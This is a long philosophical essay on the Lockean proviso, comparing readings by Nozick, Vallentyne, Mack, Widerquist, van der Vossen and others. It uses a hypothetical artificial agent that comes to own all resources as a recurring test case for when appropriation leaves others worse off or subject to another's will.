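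So far the productive agent has had to leave part of the resource for the others, but most of the readings also let it take more and pay. Vallentyne explains this with the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule forbids anyone to take a thing without the holder's consent, whatever they offer for it. A liability rule lets them take it without consent if they pay compensation, which the holder does not set. A property rule protects a car owner, since nobody may drive the car away and leave its value in cash. A factory that may pollute a river if it pays for the damage operates under a liability rule.

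Vallentyne holds that only a liability rule protects unowned resources. The productive agent can therefore take all 100 units without the others' consent if it compensates them. The table assumes that the agent can pay in goods worth the stated amount of welfare to the recipients.

| Reading | Units it may take without paying | Resulting welfare (productive agent, each other agent) | Payment if it takes all 100 units | Welfare after payment (productive agent, each other agent) |
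|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 300, 0 | 0 | 300, 0 |
| Nozickian | 64 | 192, 4 | 36 | 264, 4 |
| Sufficiency | 46 | 138, 6 | 54 | 246, 6 |
| Equal share | 10 | 30, 10 | 90 | 210, 10 |
| Equal opportunity | about 3.6 | 10.7, 10.7 | 270 | 30, 30 |
| Joint ownership | none without consent | 4, 4 | by agreement | 30, 30 if they divide it equally |

Without payment, the stricter readings reduce what the productive agent can make. Total welfare is 228 under the Nozickian proviso but only 120 under equal shares. If the agent takes everything and pays, the total is always 300, and the readings differ only in who gets it. Payment also removes the limit on taking, so under every reading except joint ownership, one agent may end up controlling the entire resource without anyone's agreement.

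Once the agent has paid, a property rule protects its holdings. The nine had to accept a price they did not set, but the agent may refuse to sell any of the resource back to them later. Vallentyne's reasons for not requiring consent do not obviously justify this difference. A more even-handed system would let other people take resources back at a fair price too, but the owner would then have less than full property rights.

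Compensation also commits the owner to keep producing. Daniel Attas objects that a duty to make up for people's losses amounts to a duty to improve the resource, which libertarians do not think owners have. Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, thinks libertarians could give up this part of their view without much trouble. In the example they would have to, because if the productive agent took all 100 units and then stopped working, the others would have neither the resource nor the payment.

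### The price when one bidder is far ahead

The payments in the table use two kinds of price. The Nozickian proviso uses each person's reservation price, the lowest payment that would leave them no worse off than if nobody had appropriated the resource. Here it is 4 for each of the nine, or 36 in all. The equal-share proviso uses the competitive value of the resource, which Vallentyne describes as the price it would fetch in an auction or a market where supply equals demand.

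George's version of the equal-share view is a tax on ground rent, the amount people would pay each year to use a site without its buildings or other improvements. The tax does not rise when the owner builds on the land, so it does not discourage building. Left-libertarians, who combine self-ownership with an egalitarian claim to natural resources, extend the idea to everything nobody made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how organisations could collect these rents, by force if an owner refused to pay, and pass them on to the people entitled to them. They could also spend money on policing or roads if this raised rents by enough to cover the cost. These organisations might be unable to collect rent from an owner stronger than everyone else combined.

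In the example, any price between 1 and 3 is competitive, because the productive agent wants all 100 units and nobody else wants any, so supply equals demand. In an auction with rising bids, the other nine would drop out at 1, and the productive agent would pay barely more than that. It would owe about 90 for its 90 excess units and keep about 210. At a price of 2, it would owe 180 and keep 120. At 3, it would owe 270 and everyone would have 30, the same result as under full equality of opportunity.

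The auction price depends on the second-best bidder. If the productive agent could get 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of the resource instead of 3, it would still pay 90 and keep 99,910, and each of the others would still get 10. But if a second agent were just as productive and could also use all 100 units, their bids would push the price up to 1,000 per unit. So an appropriator far more productive than everyone else pays little rent compared with what it gains, because it has no serious competitor.

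There is a case for the low price, since anyone could have got 1 from each unit, and the rest comes from the productive agent's own equipment, which it did not take from the others. But the equipment would produce nothing without the resource, so crediting the whole difference to the equipment is a choice, and it favours the agent. Vallentyne says that competitive value must reflect supply and demand "under morally relevant conditions", and an equal-share theorist could argue that an auction with only one serious bidder does not meet them. The theorist would then need another way to divide the gain, such as the even bargain in Cohen's example of the two farmers.

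The price appropriators pay can matter more than the choice between equal shares and equal opportunities. Vallentyne prefers equal opportunities, but he asks appropriators to pay only the competitive value of what they take beyond their fair share. At a price of 1, the productive agent would owe about 96 for 96.4 excess units and keep about 204, only 6 less than under equal shares. The others would have 10.7 each. Vallentyne notes that Otsuka's own version does not use competitive rent. The payment of 270 in the table is the amount needed to make everyone's welfare equal.

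### Do strict limits help the people they protect?

A strict limit on appropriation might slow investment so much that even the people it was meant to help would be better off without it. Kogelmann and Ogden examine this with a formal model that compares two rules. Their right-libertarian proviso lets a household claim any unowned land. This rule represents the no-limit and Nozickian readings, as well as Schmidtz's view that the proviso can even require appropriation. Their left-libertarian proviso lets each of two households claim at most half the land, as the equal-share reading does. They are unsure how well this second rule represents Otsuka's view.

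The model starts with unowned land and two households, A and B, and the results extend to more households. A household acquires land by investing in it. The households use land and labour to produce two goods. One resembles apples, which only need picking, so investment does not help. The other resembles a modern crop, which takes less labour the more periods of investment the land has had. In the first period A can invest at no cost, while B's cost is so high that it never invests, perhaps because its land is rocky or its members have not been born yet. Each period, the household with the advantage keeps it with a fixed probability, and otherwise the advantage passes to the other household. The households trade goods and land in competitive markets. Unclaimed land lies idle but does not deteriorate.

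In the first period, A claims all the land under the right-libertarian rule and half of it under the left-libertarian rule. The right-libertarian rule leads to more investment, more production and higher welfare for A. Its effect on B over two periods depends on who has the advantage in the second period. If A still has it, B can only gain from the right-libertarian rule, because any land A sells will be better. If the advantage has passed to B, B can claim the idle half for free under the left-libertarian rule but must buy improved land from A under the right-libertarian rule. B does better under the right-libertarian rule if investment improves the land enough, or if the advantage is likely enough to stay with A.

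Whatever these values are, both households end up better off under the right-libertarian rule after enough periods. This holds even if owning more land makes a household more likely to keep its advantage, as long as the household can still lose that advantage. Kogelmann and Ogden conclude that people who want to remove inequalities due to luck should not support the left-libertarian proviso, and neither should followers of Rawls who want to help the worst-off. Some left-libertarians should also take this result seriously by their own standards. For example, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, Vallentyne rejects pursuing equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

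The result concerns welfare in a sufficiently late period, and B may be worse off for many periods before that. Since the periods can represent generations, the people who lose may die before their descendants gain. Someone who thinks each person has a claim to a share of the earth need not accept that a benefit to a person's great-grandchildren compensates that person for losing their share.

The comparison also depends on how the model represents equal shares. Kogelmann and Ogden acknowledge that if both households began with titles and could trade without cost, they would bargain to an efficient outcome under either rule. But in the model's first period, half the land lies idle under the left-libertarian rule because A may not claim it and B cannot afford to invest. If B owned that half from the start, B could rent it to A, and both would gain at once.

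Kogelmann and Ogden add a version in which A may claim more than half if it pays B. They find the same long-run result, because A responds to any charge by leaving some land alone. That reasoning is less convincing when the charge equals ground rent. The productive agent with 100 units gets 3 from each unit and pays 1, so it gains by continuing to take them.

They accept that a monopoly in land would improve the relative performance of the left-libertarian rule, but expect their main results to hold unless the monopoly prevents all profitable trade. That exception could matter for a very capable artificial agent. In the model, every good requires labour, so A always has some reason to hire B, and B can use its wages to buy land. If A's machines did all the work and A didn't want to sell, A's investments would bring B nothing, and B would do better under a rule that had kept half the land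 open.

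## Welfare, freedom and independence as measures of what others lose

The currency of a proviso is what appropriators may not reduce for others, which could be welfare, resources, freedom, or independence from another's will. People who agree on the baseline and the amount can still disagree about a case if they use different currencies.

Suppose an artificial agent comes to own all the land, energy and raw materials within anyone's reach, without stealing any of it. It pays everyone ten times what they could have earned under common use, and nobody has to work. But people need its permission to build a house, plant a field or hold a meeting. It has nearly always agreed so far, though it can refuse or withdraw permission at any time.

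If loss is measured in welfare, nobody has lost anything. The agent easily satisfies the Nozickian proviso, and a large enough payment would also satisfy the sufficiency and equal-opportunity provisos.

Someone might answer that dependence is itself bad for people, so a good measure of welfare would include it. Mack (1995), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, thinks this misidentifies the wrong. In one of his examples, Adam keeps Zelda in a cage but gives her whatever is good for her according to the reader's favourite theory of welfare, so long as that theory does not make being uncaged the crucial good. Mack says Adam still wrongs her. Even if Zelda cannot fare well without using her own powers, he says, the wrong does not consist in her loss of welfare.

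Nozick never quite settles how to measure what others lose. Mack observes that he mostly seems to have welfare in mind, and sometimes wealth. But Nozick also speaks of compensating people, and a payment compensates someone only if it replaces something else she had a claim to, such as the chance to use the land.

### Counting resources or permissions

The most literal alternative is to count resources. Only the agent owns any, so on this measure everyone else has lost a great deal. But different resources are hard to compare. *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers 2021) quotes Mack's question, "How many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy?" Market prices would normally allow a comparison, but here a single seller sets them all.

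A strict resource measure also permits very little. In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist considers a proviso that entitles everyone to as many resources as they can use. Under it, people could appropriate only things so plentiful that their market price is zero, such as a roadside stone that a sculptor picks up and carves. Anyone who wants property in scarce things has to accept leaving others with less than they could use.

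One could instead count the things people are at liberty to do, which every appropriation reduces. The philosopher Allan Gibbard concludes that appropriation needs consent. He holds that one person may reduce another's opportunities without consent, for example by eating the last apple, but may not take away another's right without it. Mack replies that this restriction is much more plausible for claims than for liberties. A person whose mooring a stranger takes over has a stronger complaint than someone who has only lost the freedom to tie up at any empty mooring.

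Narveson denies that appropriation interferes with anyone who has not yet begun to use the thing. As Widerquist reports, he says that stopping people after they have started something interferes with them, while stopping them beforehand only "prevents" them. Two replies seem decisive. Widerquist imagines a baby born in a vacant lot just as somebody builds high walls around the lot. The baby had no plans to leave, so on Narveson's definition nobody interferes with it, even if guards keep it inside for life. The distinction also fails to protect owners from tax. Governments claimed the power to tax long before anyone now alive owned anything, so on the same definition they have only prevented today's owners from holding untaxed property, not interfered with them.

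Simply counting the actions people are permitted to take would not capture the agent's power over them. People can probably travel, study and build far more with its help than they could under common use, because it nearly always agrees to their requests. But they have no immunity against the agent withdrawing those permissions. A measure of freedom has to include how secure people's permissions are, as well as how many they have.

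### The ability to use one's own powers

Mack's own proviso protects world-interactive powers, his term for a person's ability to apply her talents, time and energy to things outside her body. He argues that these powers are worth little without something to use them on, so one person can disable another without touching her. Rodgers illustrates this with a case based on one of Mack's. Whenever Zelda is about to use an object, Adam waves a magic wand that he legitimately owns and sends the object out of her reach, which makes her powers useless.

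The proviso limits how owners may use their property but leaves their title intact. Rodgers compares it to the rule that a person may not put his knife in somebody's chest, even though he still owns the knife. In another of Mack's examples, Adam has to let the shipwrecked Zelda ashore on an island that he justly owns, but the island remains his.

Mack presumes that markets in a modern economy give people enough opportunities to use their abilities. Zelda must have a reliable prospect of job offers suited to someone with her abilities who is willing to adapt. A would-be academic who cannot find a post because too many people trained for the same career has no complaint, since she can try something else. Monopolies and effective cartels defeat the presumption if they deny people the opportunities that defenders of markets expect markets to provide. Separate owners can also jointly disable someone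 whom none of them would disable alone, much as many small emitters can pollute a river. Mack admits that it is then hard to say who must change. He considers the constraint fairly easy to satisfy and thinks some social democracies may well satisfy it.

The artificial agent is a monopolist, so it could not rely on the presumption. If it paid people generously but prevented them from making or doing anything, it would violate Mack's proviso however rich they were. If it reliably offered everyone tools, materials and a good choice of occupations, it would probably comply. It would still own everything, because the proviso never requires it to give anything up.

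Rodgers objects that to tell whether Zelda's powers have been disabled, we must estimate what she could have done with them if private property had never arisen. Mack had hoped to avoid that comparison, partly because it is unclear whether the relevant state of nature is the one before, during or after the last Ice Age.

A deeper objection is that self-ownership cannot justify the constraint, as Bornschein (2018) argues in *The self-ownership proviso*. Vallentyne's view that people could fully own themselves even if resources stayed in common forever suggests one reason for doubt, which is that a right over one's own body does not obviously include a right to have something to work on.

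Mack's side has two replies. Russell argues that one can separate self-ownership from rights over external things only by assuming that the self includes only the body. On a wider view of the self, depriving people of everything outside their bodies also damages what they already own. This reply helps only if there is some way to decide how much of the world belongs to each self. Mack (2010) offers a better reply in *The Natural Right of Property*, where he defends a second original right, the right not to be precluded from making things one's own. If the artificial agent lent people whatever they wanted but never sold or gave anything away, they could not acquire anything, and a larger allowance would not restore this right. But the limit on owners then rests on a right to acquire property, which people who accept only self-ownership may reject.

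### Being able to refuse

Widerquist distinguishes two ways of fulfilling the proviso. The first compares the living standards of modern workers with those of people before farming. A malnourished person who owns a mobile phone may count as well off by that test, because nobody in a state of nature could have obtained a phone at any price. The second depends on whether people can live as independently as they could with direct access to resources. Widerquist wants everyone to have enough independence to be able to refuse to work for others.

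Widerquist argues that wages cannot make up for lost access to resources, because they are already payment for work. Suppose one group of workers has a recognised claim to some land and another group has none. If employers pay each member of the first group $5,000 for the claim and then hire everyone at $30,000 a year, members of the first group end the year with $35,000 and members of the second with $30,000. If employers take the land without paying and hire everyone at the same wage, all the workers end with $30,000, and the first group has been paid for its work but not for its land. Nozick would count those wages among the benefits that offset the loss of the land, which Widerquist regards as counting them twice.

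The remedy is cash, goods or services that people receive whether or not they work, such as a basic income. Michael Otsuka, who defends the equal-opportunity proviso, would give people resources to trade with. In his example, as Varden describes it, people with disabilities own an island's beaches and everyone else owns the farmland. Each group wants what the other has, so those who cannot farm can live by selling access to the beaches, without having to work for anyone.

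Because the artificial agent pays people whether or not they work, they can refuse any job. But they are still not independent of the agent, because it can stop paying. Widerquist requires that access to a living be direct and unconditional. He describes a person who owned all the property in an area as a monarch, with nearly all the powers of a government.

Libertarians usually reply that competition gives workers enough independence. Mack argues this, and Widerquist thinks Locke probably believed it too. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* attributes a modern version to Robert Taylor, who argues that workers who can easily leave a bad employer are not under anybody's arbitrary will. This is a good answer to the fear of one particular boss, but a worker who can leave any given employer may still be unable to do without one, and competition gives no protection when there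 is only one owner. Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, doubts that we need the idea of domination to describe what workers without land or machinery lack, since other conceptions of freedom can identify it too. For the proviso, what these workers lose matters more than whether we call it domination.

### Being no more subject to others' will

Bas van der Vossen uses the competition reply to develop a measure of what others lose. He counts a person as subject to others in exercising a right to the extent that her ability to exercise it depends on their choices. To be free from subjection, she needs permission to do what living her life requires, an immunity against losing that permission, and a real opportunity to use it. His proviso allows an appropriation only if it leaves others as free from subjection as they would be if nobody had appropriated anything.

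Van der Vossen's test includes the right to acquire property. If a cartel owns everything, latecomers can acquire property only if its members agree, so they are subject to the cartel. If many employers compete for workers, a latecomer whom one employer turns away can earn property by working for another, and van der Vossen thinks this is as good as having land left to claim. The artificial agent clearly fails his test, and paying people more would not help, because they would still need its agreement to acquire property.

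This measure is close to Locke's own ideal. Varden quotes his description of people who act "without asking leave, or depending upon the Will of any other Man". According to Liberty Fund's *John Locke on Property*, Locke did not mean that everyone may do as they like, because a person would then be open to "utter subjection" by others.

Varden's geologist threatens this freedom, because the farmers' property depends on where she chooses to look for oil. One could require her to share what she knows, but that would make her spend her time on an end she had not chosen. A scientifically advanced agent could hold the same kind of power over its neighbours' property even if it owned no more than they did.

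Followers of Kant see subjection in much smaller acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection that anyone who acquires property without a public authority imposes duties on everyone else by her own choice, and no one may do this to her equals. Libertarians reply that she only activates a duty people already had to respect what others justly acquire. That could explain how a person may acquire property on her own, but it does not settle how much she may acquire.

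### Can any currency support large holdings?

Attas (2003), in *The Negative Principle of Just Appropriation*, argues that no currency gives right-libertarians what they want, which is a proviso that takes other people's interests seriously and still permits large, unequal holdings. His argument has four premises:

1. If the currency is welfare, facts about welfare help to decide what people must do, and owners must improve what they take.
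2. Libertarians reject both of these commitments.
3. If the currency is the liberty to use comparable things, large holdings of scarce resources leave others with less of it.
4. No other currency avoids both problems.

Premise 1 needs correcting in light of Spafford's point that a welfare proviso gives owners no duty to improve anything, but someone who fails to make up for others' losses never becomes an owner. Premise 2 is too broad. Some libertarians derive rights from people's interests, so they can count welfare, and Nozick limited the rights of a water hole's owner once it became the only source of water. Premise 3 looks right, and Attas suggests that the liberty measure may lead to something like Steiner's equal shares.

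Premise 4 is the most open to objection. Attas sets Mack's proviso aside because it limits the use of property and not its acquisition, and could not have considered van der Vossen's proposal, which was published 18 years later. That proposal measures what others lose by something other than welfare or the liberty to use comparable things, so it could give the right-libertarian a way to answer Attas's argument.

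Spafford argues that it does not, because van der Vossen's proviso fails wherever everything has an owner:

1. An appropriation is valid only if it leaves everyone as free from subjection as they would be had nobody appropriated anything.
2. A person is subject to another if her ability to acquire property depends on that one person's choice.
3. Once everything has an owner, a latecomer can acquire property only by working for an owner.
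4. If one person's power to appropriate depends on whether another chooses to hire the latecomer, the first is subject to the second.

Suppose X takes some land, Y takes the rest, and Z arrives later. If neither will hire Z, she cannot acquire anything. If only Y will hire her, she depends on Y. In both cases Y's appropriation is invalid. If both will hire her, Z is free from subjection, but if X had refused, she would have depended on Y, and Y could not have validly taken the land. Y's power to appropriate therefore depended on X's choice, which makes X's appropriation invalid. Adding an earlier owner, W, who is also willing to hire Z would free Y from X, but X's power would then depend on W. Each additional employer shifts the dependence to an earlier owner, so Spafford concludes that some resources must always remain unclaimed.

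Premise 1 is van der Vossen's own proposal. Premise 3 sets gifts aside, but a latecomer who lives on gifts depends on the giver. Premise 2 may be too strict, since van der Vossen sometimes says that only substantial dependence matters. Even without property, one person can eat the acorn that another wanted. Spafford answers that the dependence is then substantial or not depending on whether one describes the right as a right to eat acorns or to eat that acorn.

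Libertarians' best reply is to premise 4. Van der Vossen thinks that Z, who can appropriate nothing, is free from subjection if enough people would hire her. The same should be true of Y, because if X's refusal stopped Y from appropriating, she could still earn property from any of the other owners. In a large market, X therefore could not subject her. If Spafford insisted that losing the power to appropriate always counts as subjection, whatever jobs are available, van der Vossen's proposal would fail immediately, because Z lost any chance to use that power as soon as everything had an owner. The chain of employers would then be unnecessary. The dispute is about whether wages can replace the chance to appropriate.

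Spafford also argues that latecomers must be left equal shares. A single pebble would not be enough, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to give some people a right to acquire more than others. He denies that leaving latecomers a sufficient amount would do, because early arrivals would then either take more than they had a right to or have a larger right than latecomers. This step is weaker, because a right to find at least one free seat on a train does not make it wrong to take two when the train is nearly empty.

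### Power and income

Spafford and van der Vossen disagree about competitive markets but agree about a sole owner. The table shows how each measure applies to rich people who depend on the artificial agent.

| Currency | Have they lost anything? | Would a larger allowance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | No | No loss to repair |
| Resources | Yes, they own none | Only if money counts as a resource |
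| Number of permitted actions | No, while the agent keeps agreeing | No loss to repair |
| Use of one's own powers (Mack) | Only if they lack reliable opportunities to use them | No |
| Independence from owners (Widerquist) | Yes, the agent can stop paying | Only if the agent could not take it back |
| Freedom from subjection (van der Vossen) | Yes, they acquire things only if the agent agrees | No |

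Measuring welfare can show a loss of income but not a loss of power, and counting permitted actions doesn't show a loss of power either. Mack's measure detects the owner's power only when the owner uses it to shut people out or leaves them unsure of their opportunities. Widerquist's and van der Vossen's measures detect that power even when the owner is generous.

Van der Vossen's measure can miss a loss of income. Suppose thousands of small owners enclose all the pasture in a country, and wages settle a tenth below what herders used to live on. Workers can easily change employers, so nobody is subject to anyone, but they are all poorer. A. John Simmons's version of the proviso, as Varden quotes it, would count this loss as well as subjection, because it requires both an undiminished level of material well-being and "independence and opportunity". To meet that standard, instead of paying people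 more, the artificial agent would have to transfer enough land and energy to them outright that they could live well on what they owned even if it stopped cooperating with them.

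## Latecomers, scarcity and limits that continue after acquisition

A finite stock of something useful may run out, and whoever arrives next gets none. Nozick discusses an argument that if this ever happens, the proviso invalidates every earlier claim to the stock, so nobody ever had permanent, inheritable property in it.

### The regress

Suppose an island has ten equal plots, and settlers arrive one at a time, each permanently claiming one. The eleventh arrival finds none left. The tenth settler's claim is invalid because it took the last land she could have used and left her worse off. But if nobody may take the tenth plot, the ninth settler made the last permissible claim and so ended the tenth settler's chance to own land. That makes the ninth claim invalid too. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, including that of the first settler, who had the whole island to choose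 from. The result would be the same with a million plots, as long as someone eventually arrived after all of them were claimed.

Nozick objects that this argument treats losing the use of land the same as losing the chance to own it. The eleventh arrival can no longer use any land, whereas the tenth settler could still have grazed animals on the last plot without owning it. Nozick counts only the loss of use, so the ninth claim can stand and the regress stops. He adds that people without plots might also be worse off if the remaining land is crowded, so the settlers might have to stop well before the ninth plot or compensate the others.

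Luper (1999) argues in *Natural Resources, Gadgets and Artificial Life* that Nozick's reading permits too much. He imagines a world in which half the resources are as much as everyone alive can use, and one person takes the other half as private property. Nobody runs short, but nobody else may claim anything, because any further claim would leave too little in common. Luper expects everyone except the owner to object, and thinks Locke would have too. They would object to losing the chance to become owners, which van der Vossen's measure would count as a loss but a welfare measure would not.

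The economist Anthony de Jasay, writing for Econlib, accepts the regress and extends it to undiscovered resources. Each time a prospector finds a gold mine, other prospectors become slightly less likely to find one as good, so unexplored territory does not supply "enough and as good" either. De Jasay expects the cost of comparable finds to keep rising. That is doubtful where a first discovery teaches others how to look, but fair for a finite stock from which people take the best deposits first.

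### Whether scarcity requires an owner

The regress assumes that the tenth plot would still have been in good condition when the eleventh person arrived. Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, argues that it often would not. Fishermen on reefs in the Philippines and Tonga pour bleach into the water to suffocate the fish and collect them easily, but the bleach also kills the coral. If one fisherman holds back, the next crew will bleach the reef anyway, so saving it for his children requires somebody to keep the others out. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso can require people to appropriate it.

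He illustrates the change from permission to requirement with the peoples of the Labrador peninsula. While they hunted no more than the land could replace, appropriation was permissible but unnecessary. The fur trade then increased hunting until the animals began to dwindle, and clans marked out family plots. They left the meat in common, since there was still plenty of it. A hungry trespasser could kill a beaver and eat it if he left the pelt on display for the owner.

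Schmidtz also argues that appropriation reduces the stock of unclaimed things but increases the stock of things people can buy, and that latecomers get most of the benefit. He asks in what way the first 104 settlers at Jamestown, Virginia, were luckier than Americans today, since two thirds of them died before their first winter.

Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, replies that owners can increase supply only over time. On the day somebody takes a fish, there is one fewer for everyone else. Christmas (2019), in *Ambidextrous Lockeanism*, adds that the ruin of a commons is far from inevitable. Schmidtz himself describes medieval villagers who kept their pasture in good condition by limiting each household's livestock, and he accepts that a commune or a public body can restrict access as well as a private owner can.

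The argument from preservation gives nobody a reason to appropriate sunlight, because no amount of collecting today reduces tomorrow's supply the way bleaching a reef reduces next year's catch. Collectors can shade or hit one another, but users could prevent that with rules about where to put them. Schmidtz warns that a commons is not a "time capsule", but an unmined asteroid comes close to being one because its metal does not deteriorate. If a rival mines it first, the metal goes to the rival but is not wasted.

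Schmidtz's argument about production still applies, because uncollected sunlight, like the idle land in Kogelmann and Ogden's model, produces nothing. The argument is a good reason to let people build collectors and to protect the collectors long enough to repay the investment, but a much weaker reason to give the builder all future sunlight. Latecomers benefit from what the builder produces only if they receive some of it.

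Luper proposes an arrangement between open access and permanent ownership. Everyone may collect sunlight freely while there is enough for all. Once demand exceeds supply, those who want more buy collection rights limited in place and time, and the proceeds go in equal parts to people who are not using their own shares. Rights to future sunlight would probably be very cheap, but the present generation is not allowed to buy them and leave them to its children.

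### Discovery, and the case for dropping the proviso

Perhaps the first settlers took nothing from anyone because they created what they took. The economist Israel Kirzner defends a "finders-keepers" rule in the Mercatus Center's *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice*. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he argues that an opportunity nobody has noticed does not yet exist in any economically significant sense. The person who notices it creates it out of nothing, and people generally think creators are entitled to what they create. *The entrepreneurial theory of ownership* (Sazonov, 2025) develops this into a general theory of property, on which nobody can use a natural resource until someone has made an entrepreneurial judgement about it.

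An example from Luper counts against Kirzner's argument. In it, the whole human race lives underground until two scientists, after years of digging, reach the surface and discover sunlight. On Kirzner's argument they have created an opportunity where none existed, yet Luper finds it absurd that they should own the sun's light. He would reward discoverers with a temporary monopoly on new commercial uses, just long enough to make searching worthwhile. Kirzner's argument would also give little support to an artificial agent that claimed the sun's output, because people noticed sunlight long ago and the agent could have discovered only a better way of collecting it.

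Other writers accept that the proviso condemns property under scarcity, and therefore reject the proviso. De Jasay asks why someone who takes an opportunity owes anything to people who could have taken it and did not. Kinsella, in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*, argues that nobody has grounds to object when someone takes an unowned thing, because only an owner would have such grounds. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, also reports this defence. But if somebody fences off an unowned path, the people who used to walk along it can object to losing that liberty without claiming that they owned the path.

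Makovi makes an economic argument based on Harold Demsetz's theory that people establish property rights only when a resource becomes scarce enough for the benefits of excluding others to exceed the costs. For example, a householder who lets a guest pour a glass of tap water would object if the guest filled a tanker. If Demsetz is right, the proviso permits appropriation only when the resource is too plentiful to be worth claiming. Makovi calls such a rule "self-defeating", a term he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

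Hans-Hermann Hoppe, another economist, holds that the purpose of property is to prevent conflict over scarce things. If every latecomer could challenge an owner for leaving too little, there would be more conflict. Makovi adds that some people would then appropriate nothing, while others would use up what they had before anyone could challenge them. Hoppe also denies that taking an unowned thing leaves anyone worse off, since anyone else could have taken it earlier if they had recognised its value.

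Hoppe's last claim does not hold for people who were not yet born, or for people who knew what an asteroid was worth but had no spacecraft. Makovi's argument from scarcity works against a proviso that requires takers to leave as much of the same resource as there was before. But he grants that it does not affect Nozick's version, which he rejects because he thinks nobody can compare one person's gains with another's losses.

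Uncertainty is a real problem, but a legal system could reduce it by setting limits and payments in advance. Jason Brennan, whom Makovi cites, suggests using the proviso to choose the rules of property and then enforcing only those rules, much as an umpire enforces the rules of a game and not the reasons for them. Owners would then know what the rules allow. However, Brennan provides no remedy when the rules let somebody take too much, so the rules would need to limit very large holdings from the start.

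### The last water hole

Nozick's proviso continues to bind owners after they acquire property. In his example, all the water holes in a desert dry up except one. Its owner acquired it properly and did not cause the drought, but he may no longer charge whatever he likes. Nozick says that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, which forbids any use of the property that puts others below their baseline.

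Nozick holds that the owner never had a right to turn thirsty people away, because his title was limited from the start. The emergency therefore does not override any right of his. Nozick makes an exception if the owner's special precautions kept the waterhole full, presumably because other people would not have had that water otherwise. An artificial agent whose energy supply survived a disaster could use the same defence if it had prepared for the disaster, but not if it had just been lucky.

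*The Lockean Proviso* (2020) finds a serious conflict between the proviso and the rest of Nozick's theory. The objection is reasonable, because Nozick otherwise holds that just steps from a just start cannot lead to an unjust result. His best defence is that a buyer gets only the rights that the seller had, and no seller of a water source ever had the right to turn away people with nothing else to drink.

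Makovi objects that the shadow makes each person's ownership depend on everyone else's luck. He also discusses Preston Werner's example of a tsunami that destroys one person's supply of a once plentiful resource and spares another's. Werner argues that the shadow could then require forced labour or even organ donation, which would conflict with self-ownership. Makovi replies that the case would never arise, because nobody bothers to claim what is plentiful. That may be true of people who do not expect a shortage, but an agent that predicted one before anybody else would have a strong reason to claim the resource early.

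The shadow also explains Nozick's ban on buying up all the drinkable water. He imagines a buyer who avoids rising prices by making secret bids to all the owners at once. Each owner sells, believing he can easily buy more water from the others. A human buyer would find this hard to arrange, but an automated one could send thousands of bids in the same second. Nozick says that the original appropriations and the sales together violate the proviso, although neither the original appropriations nor any single sale does so alone.

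A fixed baseline matters most when somebody takes a large total in small amounts. Suppose a desert has 100 wells, any 40 of which would supply everyone, and a company buys and closes one well each week. For 60 weeks nobody goes short. Each later purchase takes away a fortieth of the water people need. If a court compared people's situation only with the week before and ignored small losses, the company could close every well. Nozick keeps the baseline fixed, so after 80 purchases he would compare having half the water people need with having enough.

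On this approach, the company may not close the 61st well unless it compensates everyone who would go short, even though that well is no bigger than the others. Its title to the first 60 remains valid, because Nozick says the regress does not run from later purchases back to earlier ones. Dividing the wells among ten subsidiaries would not help the company, since his limit also covers owners who act together.

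A small holding in the right place can have the same effect. Makovi describes a case from the libertarian economist Walter Block, in which somebody claims a ring of land and lets nobody cross it to the unowned land in the middle. Block would make the claim conditional on leaving a way through. Kinsella rejects that condition and says "tough luck" to the people outside. Under Nozick's proviso, anyone who used to graze animals in the middle would have a good complaint, since the ring deprives them of the whole area.

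### People not yet born

Luper imagines 12 people who can each use exactly a twelfth of the world's resources. If each takes a twelfth, none of them has a complaint. They then raise 24 children and leave everything to six of them. The other 18 own nothing, although their parents did no more to create the earth than they did. Like most theorists, Schmidtz thinks the proviso covers such latecomers. He quotes John Sanders, who asks how anyone could require people to leave enough for their contemporaries but not for the next generation.

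One answer is that people who do not exist yet have no rights. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, trace this to the view that rights protect choices, so only someone who can already choose has them. They admit that this view is hard to accept in some cases. A man who sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who will come into existence tomorrow seems to violate her rights. The rival view is that rights protect interests, which allows future people to have rights now. The disagreement matters less when generations overlap, because newcomers can claim a share once they exist.

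Steiner and Vallentyne's example starts with natural resources worth 90 units and 10 people, each of whom may appropriate 9. Twenty more people then come into existence, and an equal share falls to 3. Each of the first ten must give up 6 units or pay for them, and the 60 units released are enough to give every newcomer 3. When parents choose to have a child, Steiner and Vallentyne think the parents should provide the child's share before anyone else has to.

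If shares shrink in this way, the regress argument no longer undermines the first settlers' titles, because it was an argument against permanent titles and theirs would have been conditional from the beginning. But equal shares of a fixed stock shrink towards nothing if new generations never stop arriving. Steiner and Vallentyne avoid this by assuming a finite number of generations. Sunlight is easier to share over time. Luper gives each generation the light the sun produces during that generation's lifetime, so nobody has to save any for later.

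Steiner and Vallentyne think that a proviso should limit use as well as ownership. Someone could claim no property and still ruin most of the world's resources. Without a limit on use, an artificial agent could consume a whole asteroid belt and still comply with the proviso, as long as it never claimed to own the belt.

### Whether speed matters

Suppose there are 100 asteroids worth mining, and ordinary companies would have claimed one a year. The companies would have taken a century to claim them all. If an artificial agent instead claims all 100 in the first year, nearly everyone alive is a latecomer by the second, and the regress takes only one step to reach the agent.

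On Nozick's reading, the others' losses build up gradually. Nobody else could have used the fiftieth asteroid for 50 years, so the claim to it does not make them worse off until then. Under Nozick's suggestion that a finder's rights should shrink over time, the agent's exclusive rights to each asteroid would expire on a different date. After 50 years, the agent would have to open the fiftieth asteroid to others or, if it had already used up the metal, compensate them. It could keep whatever it had gained by being early.

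These dates would be as hard to estimate as the right length for a patent, because other companies would have little reason to build ships once the agent had claimed everything. Estimates are easier when rivals are already on their way. Nozick cites Hastings Rashdall's example of a traveller who reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of others who will also reach it. The others would arrive within hours, so his lead could justify at most a few hours of exclusive use.

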